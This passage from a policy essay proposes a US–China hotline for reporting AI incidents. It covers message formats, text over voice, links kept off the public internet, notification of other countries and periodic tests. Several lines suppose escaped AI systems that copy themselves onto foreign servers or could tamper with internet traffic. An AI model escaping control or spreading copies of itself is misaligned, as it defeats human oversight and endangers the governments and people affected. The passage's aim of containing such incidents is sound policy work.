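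The receiver would have to acknowledge the message within, say, 15 minutes and answer any question about origin with "ours", "not ours" or "we do not know yet". Both governments should agree in advance that a report is not an admission of legal responsibility, because a government that expects to be held liable for damages will consult its lawyers before it warns anyone.

Text is better than speech for a crisis link, as it was for the Washington–Moscow hotline in 1963, and AI's ability to imitate a leader's voice is a new reason to prefer it. Each side could write in its own language, using phrases that translators had agreed on beforehand, including one that covers both "AI" and "SI". The link should not run over the public internet, where an escaped system might read or alter the messages. Staff could confirm each message with a code from a printed book.

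The same form would work with other countries. A US–China channel would not have helped Australia in the Medicare case, and it would not carry a warning to Britain about the copy in Manchester. The 1986 convention is a useful model because it lets a government notify many others through one report to the IAEA. No international body has that role for AI incidents, so for now the US would have to send the message to each government separately.

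Regular tests would show whether the arrangement worked. The old hotline operators exchanged test messages every hour, but these showed only that the machines were running. An AI channel would need a harder test once or twice a year. One side would send the address of a harmless server in the other's territory, and both would record how long it took someone to find the server.
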